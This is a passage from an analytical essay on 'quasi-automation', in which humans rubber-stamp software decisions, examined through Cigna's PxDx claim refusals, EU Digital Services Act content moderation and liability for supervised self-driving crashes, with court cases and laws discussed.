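Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It later published a press release, Cigna (2023), and a longer undated fact sheet. In the fact sheet, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments to doctors. It makes these points:

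- PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test.
- Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. The refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims.
- Nobody goes without care, because the review takes place after treatment. Most patients pay nothing extra, since a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim.
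- The treating doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code, and Cigna will then pay it automatically. Otherwise the refusal is open to appeal.
- The software matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Medicare, the federal insurance programme, uses a similar process. Cigna goes further, because its medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating doctor.
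- The savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans Cigna runs, and its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's report. If 6% of claims end in refusal, 300,000 refusals imply about five million PxDx claims in two months, which is plausible for a company with 18 million members. A high payment rate does not show how carefully doctors considered the refusals, and the fact sheet does not state how long they spent on each one.

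The comparison with Medicare is disputed. ProPublica reported that Medicare's system automatically blocks claims with the wrong codes but does not reject claims on medical grounds. The difference matters because an insurer may not need a doctor to point out a coding error. In a court filing, Cigna (2025) again denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits having used it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

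Appeals protect only the patients who file them, and few do. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, which would leave 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals in place. That 5% is higher than the rate across US insurers in 2021, when customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals, as Ali Rogin reported on PBS News Hour. Resubmitting a claim is easier, but it works only if another accurate code is on the list.

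### Pressure on the doctors

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. More is known about the pressure on doctors in another part of the company, who decided whether to approve treatment in advance. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) tells the story of Debby Day, who had worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years.

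Day found mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, including wrong names and wrong body parts. In one case a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file, avoiding an almost certain refusal. But according to Day, managers cared more about speed and warned her in 2020 that Cigna might dismiss her if she did not work faster. She described "Deny, deny, deny" as the easiest way to meet the targets.

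This account comes from one former employee and does not concern PxDx, but it casts doubt on Cigna's claim that its doctors have no incentive to refuse.

### What the courts have decided

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused through PxDx. The named defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed.

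In its motion to dismiss the case, Cigna (2024) argued that it had complied with section 1367.01(e) because the patients alleged that doctors had refused the claims in batches, and did not allege that anyone else had refused them.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients said their plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity. Cigna's reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, even under the legal standard most favourable to Cigna. He applied the same reasoning to the California statute, and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

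At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked as the patients described.

He also dismissed much of the case. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, the first named plaintiff, and two others could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims, and they had none to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that people suing insurers often cannot prove that an algorithm handled their claims. The judge dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, at least for now, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

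The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. Some of the patients could continue to argue that it breached its duties under ERISA, the federal employee benefits law, and under California's unfair competition law. They could seek an order making Cigna change its process, but the order would not establish that any particular test was necessary.

By August 2026 the named plaintiffs were Samantha Dababneh, whose claim was also for a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch, who had received injections for a pinched nerve. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that the case should proceed as a class action. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

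A second proposed class action began in Connecticut in November 2023. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), a page tracking the case, records that Cigna asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it was based on a "misleading" news article. The case was still ongoing in August 2026, and the parties in both cases had agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once. That testimony could establish what the doctors saw on their screens.

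### Would newer laws catch batch signing?

Section 1367.01(e) is awkward to apply to PxDx because it forbids any unqualified "individual" to refuse care, and software is not an individual. Read literally, the section might permit a doctor to sign any refusal a computer selects, which is roughly what Cigna argued.

California has since closed most of that gap. SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025, after the refusals in the lawsuit. It prohibits artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician may make that decision, and the clinician must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's medical history.

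PxDx, as the former employees described it, would probably fail this test, because a doctor who signs 50 refusals in 10 seconds without opening a file has not considered anyone's individual circumstances. It would not help Cigna to deny that the system is an algorithm, since it is plainly a software tool. Nor would it help to point out that the review follows treatment, since the act covers later reviews too.

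Slightly slower reviews would be harder to catch, for example if the screen showed a two-line summary of each patient's history and the doctor spent 15 seconds on it. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, and the insurer could cite the words "where applicable" to argue that a vitamin D claim needs no more history than that. A regulator would need the insurer's logs, and probably a sample of the files, to show that the doctor had missed something relevant.

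Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity refusal individually and exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. The requirement for individual review addresses batch signing most clearly, although a doctor could still click through the claims one at a time. Texas's Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars companies that review claims from using an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly". This could apply to PxDx even if a doctor glanced at each file, depending on whether choosing the claims for refusal counts as partly making the decision.

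State laws like these don't protect every patient. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to run the plan, and ERISA generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Patients in these plans may have to rely on the plan's wording and on a judge who agrees with Drozd that a decision by a medical director means more than pushing a button.

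## Content moderators and the Digital Services Act

Cigna needed doctors' signatures because only clinicians could refuse care on medical grounds. By contrast, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets a social media company's software remove a post or close an account by itself, as long as the company discloses the automation. The act requires human involvement only when a user complains, and even then it is disputed whether a person must look at each complaint.

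Content moderators check whether posts, pictures and videos break the law or the platform's rules. Their work at Facebook was one of Wagner's three examples of quasi-automation.

### Seconds per post at Facebook

Facebook's software determined what moderators saw and when. According to Wagner, this depended on how many users had complained about a post, what they had complained about, how urgent Facebook thought the matter was, whether the media were covering the case, and whether the complaint came from a privileged source, such as a judge or police officer. Except in very urgent cases such as self-harm, dozens of users might have to complain before a moderator saw the post.

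Moderators then had a few seconds to decide each case. Many worked for outside contractors, and some in the Philippines handled thousands of cases a day for a few dollars an hour. A moderator who handles 3,000 cases in an eight-hour day has under ten seconds for each. Other software then checked their answers for validity and consistency. Wagner compared this to coding a large dataset, which is very different from deciding what people may publish. He suspected that Facebook kept moderators partly to suggest that humans were in control.

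The job clearly did badly on several of Wagner's criteria, including time, qualification and support. It is less clear that moderators lacked agency, because the order in which cases are reviewed doesn't determine their outcome. Wagner relied largely on press reports and anecdotes, and gave no figure for how often moderators left a reported post up. If they left up half of the reported posts, they were making real decisions, however hasty. The software that checked their answers is more worrying, because moderators who lose marks for disagreeing with it will learn to predict its answers. But Wagner didn't establish what happened to moderators whose answers failed the check.

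### What has changed since 2019

Software now removes many posts that no moderator has seen. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) that TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions in the second half of 2025 as fully automated. These decisions are not quasi-automation because they are openly automated.

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderators get the cases that are difficult for software. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, quotes Meta's explanation that its AI sends some posts to review teams, who "make the final decision", and that the software learns from their answers. These moderators have a better claim to be deciding than those who confirm flags all day. But as Enarsson points out, it is unclear how reliably the software identifies the posts that need human review.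 If it misclassifies a post with high confidence, the moderator never sees it.

A case from 2023 shows how much human reviewers can contribute. A news outlet posted a video on Facebook of a Pakistani politician telling parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's software flagged it 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One moderator thought it broke the rules and another didn't, so Meta asked its policy experts, who decided to leave it up. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews difficult cases, agreed. Because the first two moderators disagreed, they can't both have been rubber-stamping the flag, although few posts get this much attention.

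Platforms have also begun to use large language models. Meta announced in January 2025 that it was using them to give a second opinion on some posts before it took action. In the Pakistani case, a person gave the second opinion. A language model can explain its answer, which might help a moderator find a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing.

Some companies have cut moderation jobs, including TikTok, which laid off 300 moderators in Amsterdam in 2024. In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) took the layoffs as a hint that TikTok would rely more heavily on automation. If platforms keep people mainly for complaints and difficult cases, the number of moderators will matter less than what the remaining moderators can do.

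### Disclosure first, people later

Suppose a drag performer advertises a show with an insult that friends will recognise as a joke, and TikTok's software removes the post as hate speech. Enarsson cites research that has found mistakes of this kind.

Article 17 of the DSA requires the platform to send the performer a "statement of reasons". The duty also applies when a platform makes a post less visible, stops payments or suspends an account. The statement must, according to the text published by the Council of the EU, give the facts behind the decision, the rule the post broke and the ways to challenge the decision. Under Article 17(3)(c), it must also disclose any use of automated means in making the decision, and whether software detected the post.

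These disclosures can be confusing. Enarsson quotes a statement about hate speech in which TikTok says it enforces its rules through "a mix of technology and human moderation", then discloses that it used automated measures both to detect the violation and to make the decision. A hurried reader might stop at the first part and assume that a moderator had seen the post.

The performer can then complain under Article 20. The platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and restore the post if the complaint shows the removal was unjustified. Under Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not take them "solely on the basis of automated means". Under Recital 58, in the act's preamble, complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used".

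The act does not require a person to take part in the original removal. A separate EU regulation on terrorist content calls for human oversight of technical measures, but the DSA's general rules leave the choice to the platform. Enarsson objects that this shifts part of the responsibility to users, who have to ask for the human judgment that might have prevented the mistake. That judgment can also come too late, since the show will be over if the platform takes three days to restore the advertisement.

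This arrangement removes one motive for quasi-automation, because a platform that may lawfully automate a removal does not need a token moderator to approve it. The motive returns at the complaint stage, where a platform might use a reviewer's quick click to show that its decision was not "solely" automated.

As under the Platform Work Directive, involving a person in the decision doesn't remove these rights. Whether software or a moderator removed the post, the user gets a statement of reasons and can complain.

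### What 439 million statements show

Platforms also send their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public DSA Transparency Database. The Commission's website has shown more than 3.8 billion statements for a single six-month period. Most of these come from a few marketplaces, such as Google Shopping, rather than from social media, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that summarises the data.

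Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements from eight large social media platforms, covering 25 September 2023 to 25 January 2024. They compared how the platforms found content, how they decided what to do about it, how long they took and which countries each decision covered. They also used the platforms' own reports on users and moderators.

TikTok submitted 235 million of the statements, more than half. Facebook followed with 96 million, Pinterest with 73 million, YouTube with 22 million and Instagram with 11 million. Snapchat submitted 1.4 million, X about 608,000 and LinkedIn fewer than 49,000. The number of users cannot explain differences this large, since X and TikTok each reported about 125 million monthly users in the EU.

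The researchers concluded that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically, but gave no overall percentage. Their 99% figure is the share of decisions that applied uniformly across the EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area, not the share that were automated.

Greater automation was associated with faster action. TikTok relied heavily on automated detection and usually acted quickly. In France, where people found more of the content and made more of the decisions, the median delay was over 30 days. YouTube combined automated detection with human review, and its median delay sometimes exceeded 100 days. A long delay doesn't show that a moderator thought carefully, because the post may have spent most of that time in a queue. Moderators may also get the hardest cases, which would take longer under any system.

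X reported that people made all its decisions, each on the day they found the content. But its transparency reports mentioned automated tools, so Papaevangelou and Votta considered its data unreliable. The platforms fill in the database themselves, so it is only indirect evidence of how they made their decisions.

### What "partially automated" can hide

The database form has one field for whether software detected the content and another for whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, which explains how to submit statements, includes a sample record in which an outside organisation reported the content and the platform marked the decision as partially automated. The record does not show what part a person played in the decision.

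A platform could plausibly use the term "partially automated" for three different kinds of moderation. Suppose software flags a photograph as a possible violation. A moderator might study the picture and its caption for five minutes before removing it, which would be decision support. Another might confirm the software's answer in two seconds, which would probably be quasi-automation. Or a moderator might judge one copy carefully and leave the software to remove 10,000 others.

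Trujillo and colleagues compared the labels with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. They analysed 630 million statements from the same eight platforms that Papaevangelou and Votta studied. The table shows some of the results.

| Platform | Statements | Label in the database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Fairly consistent with the labels |
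| Facebook and Instagram | 237 million | None fully automated | Extensive automated moderation |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated | Very high levels of solely automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Nearly all without automation | Includes accuracy figures for automated systems |

Pinterest's labels might be the result of copying one person's decision to many posts. The company reported that people had detected nearly all the content, and that the median decision came 372 days after a user had created the post. Both facts would fit if a person banned one picture and software then removed old copies of it. Somebody would have made a decision in that case, but a user who had posted a copy with a different caption could rightly object that nobody had considered their post.

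Meta's labels are harder to accept at face value. It had also avoided the "fully automated" label in the database's early months, when Facebook and Instagram together submitted 107 million statements in four months. Papaevangelou and Votta put the number of moderators for the two platforms at 1,362 at about that time. If a moderator had taken part in every decision, and the moderators had done nothing else for 85 eight-hour days, they would have had about 31 seconds per decision and no time to review the posts they left up.

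The estimate is rough, because platforms count moderators in different ways and Facebook had about 15,000 worldwide. If all of them had worked only on these European decisions, they would have averaged nearly six minutes on each. More likely, many of the decisions involved no individual human review, as Meta's reports also suggest.

Trujillo and colleagues think that some of the mismatches arise because platforms interpret the same terms differently, and that separate teams at X probably handle the database and the reports. This explanation is more charitable than deception, and it is likely, since X handled the database badly but produced one of the better reports. The researchers recommend clearer definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation. These would help, but exposing rubber-stamping would also require data on review times and override rates.

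### The latest reports and the first penalties

Platforms must publish transparency reports as well as individual statements. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, starting with the reports for the second half of that year. In principle, outsiders can now check a platform's totals against the database.

The totals that platforms report often differ from those in the database. According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its rules, but the database contained only 170,000. LinkedIn reported four million such actions, against 150,000 in the database. X reported nearly 21 million but had submitted statements for none of them, because it files statements only about illegal content. It had also marked almost all the statements it did submit as decisions made without automation on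 the day the user posted the content, which the researchers called implausible.

The reports also include error rates for the software. Facebook gives its precision as 0.96, meaning that four in every 100 posts the software identifies as violations are not. If that rate applied to all 184 million of Facebook's statements, more than seven million would be mistakes. The software's recall is 0.52, so it misses nearly half of the posts it should catch. YouTube's recall for users' content is 0.0015, which is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently.

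A platform that breaches the act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The company, not the moderator, pays the fine, and the act doesn't require a statement of reasons to name the person who took the decision. In this respect, moderators are better off than Cigna's medical directors, whose names appeared on the refusal letters.

Enforcement has so far had little to do with the automation labels. The European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the platform's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In a more relevant case, against Meta, the Commission reached the preliminary view in October 2025 that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed. This would affect the reviewer as much as the user, because a moderator who reconsiders the drag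 performer's advertisement without being told about the joke has little more information than the software had.

### Does every complaint need a person?

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that Article 20 does not require a moderator to read each complaint. They note that it refers to decisions "under the supervision" of staff, which could mean overseeing the system as a whole. Under Recital 58, the complaint "systems" should be subject to human review, rather than the complaints themselves.

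Griffin and Stallman's practical argument is about scale. YouTube removed nine million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, so even if few users complain, the number of complaints may be enormous. Moderators already have strict quotas and poor working conditions, and people tend to defer to software even when conditions are better. Griffin and Stallman therefore expect a duty to review everything to produce more rubber-stamping. They also doubt that having a badly paid worker on another continent glance at a user's post serves that user's dignity.

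They would rather have fewer, well-paid experts examine representative samples of decisions. The experts would need to know why the software had flagged a post, and their corrections would go back into the system. The experts could also concentrate on sensitive subjects, such as false claims about voting before a close election.

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 complaints in a month, and its software would wrongly reject 8,000 of them. Moderators who spend 30 seconds on each complaint would need about 830 hours. In the same time, experts could spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 randomly chosen complaints. They would find about 400 mistakes, which is enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. They would probably also notice that the software misunderstands drag performers' jokes, and the platform could then correct the software for everyone.

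But the sample would leave out about 7,600 users with justified complaints, and their posts would stay down unless the platform rechecked their cases with the corrected software. If hurried moderators caught only a quarter of the mistakes, they would restore 2,000 posts, five times as many as the experts. Sampling could still prevent more mistakes in later months, so the better method depends partly on how quickly the platform acts on what the experts find.

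The wording of the act also gives opponents of sampling a good argument. Article 20(6) applies to the "decisions" in Article 20(5), which are the platform's reasoned answers to individual complaints. If software rejects the drag performer's complaint and no expert picks it for the sample, that decision seems to have been entirely automated. Enarsson reads the act as requiring human review once a user contests a decision, but not before.

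EU copyright law could be used to support either side. Article 17(9) of the 2019 Copyright Directive provides that "decisions" to remove or block users' uploads "shall be subject to human review". Griffin and Stallman's side could argue that lawmakers knew how to demand human review of decisions and chose different words in the DSA. Their opponents could argue that "not solely on the basis of automated means" is just another way to demand it.

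Recent figures suggest that complaints are worth making. In one half-year, most of the large social platforms reversed between 30% and 46% of the decisions that users contested, although YouTube reversed only 9.6% and Snapchat 11.8%. A complaints process that reverses a third of contested decisions does more than approve what the software did. But the figures don't show whether people or a second program made the reversals, and users are more likely to complain when they have a good case.

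The two sides are closer on serious cases. Griffin and Stallman think that someone who loses a whole account should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them properly, with possible exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. This would focus human attention on the users with the most to lose and leave sampling for matters such as a hidden comment. That division is sensible, but Article 20(6) does not distinguish between removing an account and hiding a comment.

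### Closed accounts and the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR does make such a distinction, because it covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It can apply to moderation, since posts linked to an account are personal data and moderation software processes them. Closing an account has a legal effect because it ends or restricts a contract between the user and the platform. It is less clear that hiding one comment has a significant enough effect.

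The SCHUFA judgment may extend the article to cases in which a moderator formally decides. If the moderator draws strongly on the software's flag, the flag itself could count as the automated decision, as the credit score did in that case. The platform could not then avoid the article by labelling the decision "partially automated".

Even so, a moderator may not have to approve every closure in advance. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that EU law authorises with suitable safeguards, and the DSA can be read as such a law. It accepts automated moderation and requires platforms to give users reasons and a way to complain. But the DSA regulates automated moderation without expressly authorising it, and the GDPR's preamble refers to express authorisation, which weakens this reading. A platform might instead argue that automation is necessary for its contract with the user.

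This matters for the dispute about complaints, because the user must be able to obtain human intervention whether a platform relies on the contract or, since SCHUFA, on an authorising law. A user who loses an account to software therefore has a strong claim to have a person reconsider that case, and an expert's audit of other people's cases would not satisfy it. Article 22 may not apply to a hidden comment, and whether a person must review the complaint would then depend on how the courts read Article 20.

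## Drivers who must supervise a self-driving car and answer for its crashes

A driver who supervises an automated car may have only seconds to correct its mistake, and nobody can undo a crash the way a platform can restore a wrongly deleted post days later. Driving was the first of Wagner's three examples of quasi-automation. It is also the one in which the reviewer has the most to lose, because prosecutors can charge a driver over a crash that happened while software was steering.

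Wagner suspected that the driver is there largely to reassure the public and to make a specific person liable for accidents. People are also badly suited to supervising a car. Driving software tends to go wrong by misidentifying objects, and drivers find such errors hard to predict. Supervision also consists almost entirely of concentrating, which people tend to stop doing. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of its hand, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

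### How far the car travels before the driver takes over

Wagner cited research from 2014 to 2017 which found that drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control of an automated car and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time that looks much shorter, at just under three seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

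These studies stopped timing at different points. The short times end with the driver's first action, such as touching the wheel or the brake, while the longest end when the driver is steering steadily again. A driver can grab the wheel within three seconds without having worked out what is wrong.

| What the driver has achieved | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| First response, average in Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 seconds | 85 metres |
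| Basic control, as cited by Wagner | 10 seconds | 313 metres |
| Adequate control, as cited by Wagner | 30–40 seconds | 940–1,250 metres |

Suppose a lorry has dropped its load on a motorway and the software doesn't recognise it. The driver looks up when the load is 200 metres away, and at 70 mph the car will reach it in just over six seconds. A driver who brakes after 2.7 seconds has travelled 85 metres and needs about another 75 to stop, so the car stops about 40 metres short of the load. A driver who needs 10 seconds to regain basic control hits the load first. The newer average therefore weakens Wagner's argument where braking is enough, but less so where the driver has to understand the traffic and steer around something.

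A driver's legal duties depend on the type of system, which the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades by level of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car alerts them to take over. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems for motorways, generally requires the car to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after this alert before it begins an emergency stop. Level 2 drivers don't get this time because the law treats them as supervising the whole time. Both of the following crashes involved someone who was supposed to be watching throughout.

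### Tempe, 2018: prosecutors charge the operator

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the car, was alone behind the wheel.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept restarting its prediction of her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent needless braking, and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also switched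 off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

Nobody could have acted on that warning. But Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators said Vasquez was streaming a television programme on a phone. Vasquez's lawyers said Vasquez was only listening to the programme and was checking work messages on another device.

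The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly and doing too little about operators who grow complacent. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown operators using their phones.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but no court ever compared its share of the fault with Vasquez's.

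### Key Largo, 2019: a driver drops his phone

George McGee was an ordinary customer driving his own Tesla Model S. On 25 April 2019 he ran a stop sign at a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

Much of what happened is undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out these facts before trial in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). McGee had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road. He then used the accelerator to speed up to 62 mph. The car displayed a notice that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but it kept steering. Just over a minute later, McGee dropped his phone and reached down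 for it.

The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe. It gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 45 metres away. The two sides disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking.

McGee was in a much better position to prevent the crash than the driver in Tempe, although the warning looks similar. He accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also understood that it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign.

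The case against Tesla rested more on the previous three months, when the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already been locked out once, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane country road.

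McGee's beliefs about the car were inconsistent. He knew it could not stop in all circumstances, but he thought it would stop for a parked car. Tesla had once released a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", which is close to Wagner's suspicion about supervising drivers. There was no evidence that McGee had seen it, and he did not think the public promises of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his decision to buy the car.

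### How the jury divided the blame

Before *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla had sometimes succeeded in blaming the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a bystander, who had not agreed to supervise the car.

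In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), the jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, even though the jury found the driver twice as responsible. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

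Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

The punitive award is the largest sum at stake. Tesla argues that Florida law doesn't allow punitive damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards. If the court disagrees, Tesla wants the award either capped at three times its share of the compensatory damages, which would be $127.7 million, or limited to the amount of that share. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the threefold cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M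 Autopilot crash verdict*.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla, told the court that punitive damages are unavailable when a third party bears primary responsibility for the injury. This rule would matter well beyond this crash, because a Level 2 system always has a driver with a duty to watch, and a jury will often assign that driver most of the fault. The manufacturer could then still owe compensation but not punitive damages, however carelessly it had relied on the driver.

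### Three accounts of misplaced blame

Wagner linked binary liability, the search for a single culprit, to a social need to blame someone. He thought this search left the system unexamined once a person had taken the blame. He noted suggestions that companies had blamed drivers even when the software was at fault.

Binary liability only partly describes the law. The Miami jury's form let it divide fault by percentage, as American courts did long before cars could steer themselves. The Tempe prosecutions fit the theory better, because criminal courts do not divide guilt by percentage and because it is much easier to prove that an operator was looking at a phone than to prove that a company's safety planning amounted to a crime.

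In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compared the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the person nearest to the accident absorbs the blame despite having had little control. Elish developed the idea from older disasters, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the confusing systems they were trying to manage.

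Vasquez fits this description in part. Uber chose the one-second delay, the single operator and the light supervision, and Vasquez answered in court for the crash. But Vasquez could have watched the road, and so deserved some of the blame. McGee fits the description less well, because he overrode the speed limit himself and the jury also held Tesla liable.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe the same kind of manoeuvre from the organisation's side. They define agency laundering by five conditions:

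1. Someone is morally responsible for a certain matter.
2. They arrange for another process, person or entity to play a causal part in it.
3. They present that other party as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
4. This obscures how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened.

In their example, which involves no technology, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing its supporters, so they appoint a committee whose members will certainly vote to abolish it. When people complain, the head replies that the committee decided. The wrong lies mainly in the fifth condition, because colleagues can no longer demand the head's real reasons. If the head had appointed the committee out of a sincere belief in democratic government, this would not have been laundering, even with the same vote.

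A company can launder its agency through software, by telling a customer that the algorithm decided. The definition also covers laundering through a person, so it applies to quasi-automation. The invented lender is responsible for its refusals, but has a reviewer confirm them and presents the reviewer as a real check. The letter carries the employee's name, which obscures the lender's own choices, such as the cut-off score and the 72 seconds. This case meets all five conditions. They are harder to establish for Uber in Tempe, because hiring someone to watch an unfinished system is a sensible precaution if the company means it. We would need to know whether Uber's managers really expected a lone operator to stay alert for hours, or hadn't thought hard about it, which would be careless but wouldn't be laundering.

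### The case for holding the driver responsible

Drivers accept their duty knowingly. They hold a licence, and Tesla's cars remind them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they turn on the steering feature. Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee only had to look up to see the danger, whereas a bank employee with 72 seconds and no payslips cannot find the mistake even by trying hard.

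Removing the driver's liability might also make drivers less careful, and pedestrians would suffer. This is a serious objection to any theory that treats the supervising driver mainly as a victim. But McGee's record suggests that liability has limits as a deterrent. He risked his own life as well as a lawsuit, and 23 lockouts had not changed his habits. A lockout that he couldn't cancel by shifting into park might have been more effective. He is only one driver, however, and nobody can count the drivers who watch the road because they fear the consequences.

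The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) also argues that liability could discourage innovation. The plaintiffs said that the Model S should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, monitored them with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. The brief replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects beside the road could make a car stop for threats that don't exist and be hit from behind. It argues that if offering one safety feature exposes a manufacturer to liability for leaving out three more, the manufacturer may decide to offer none.

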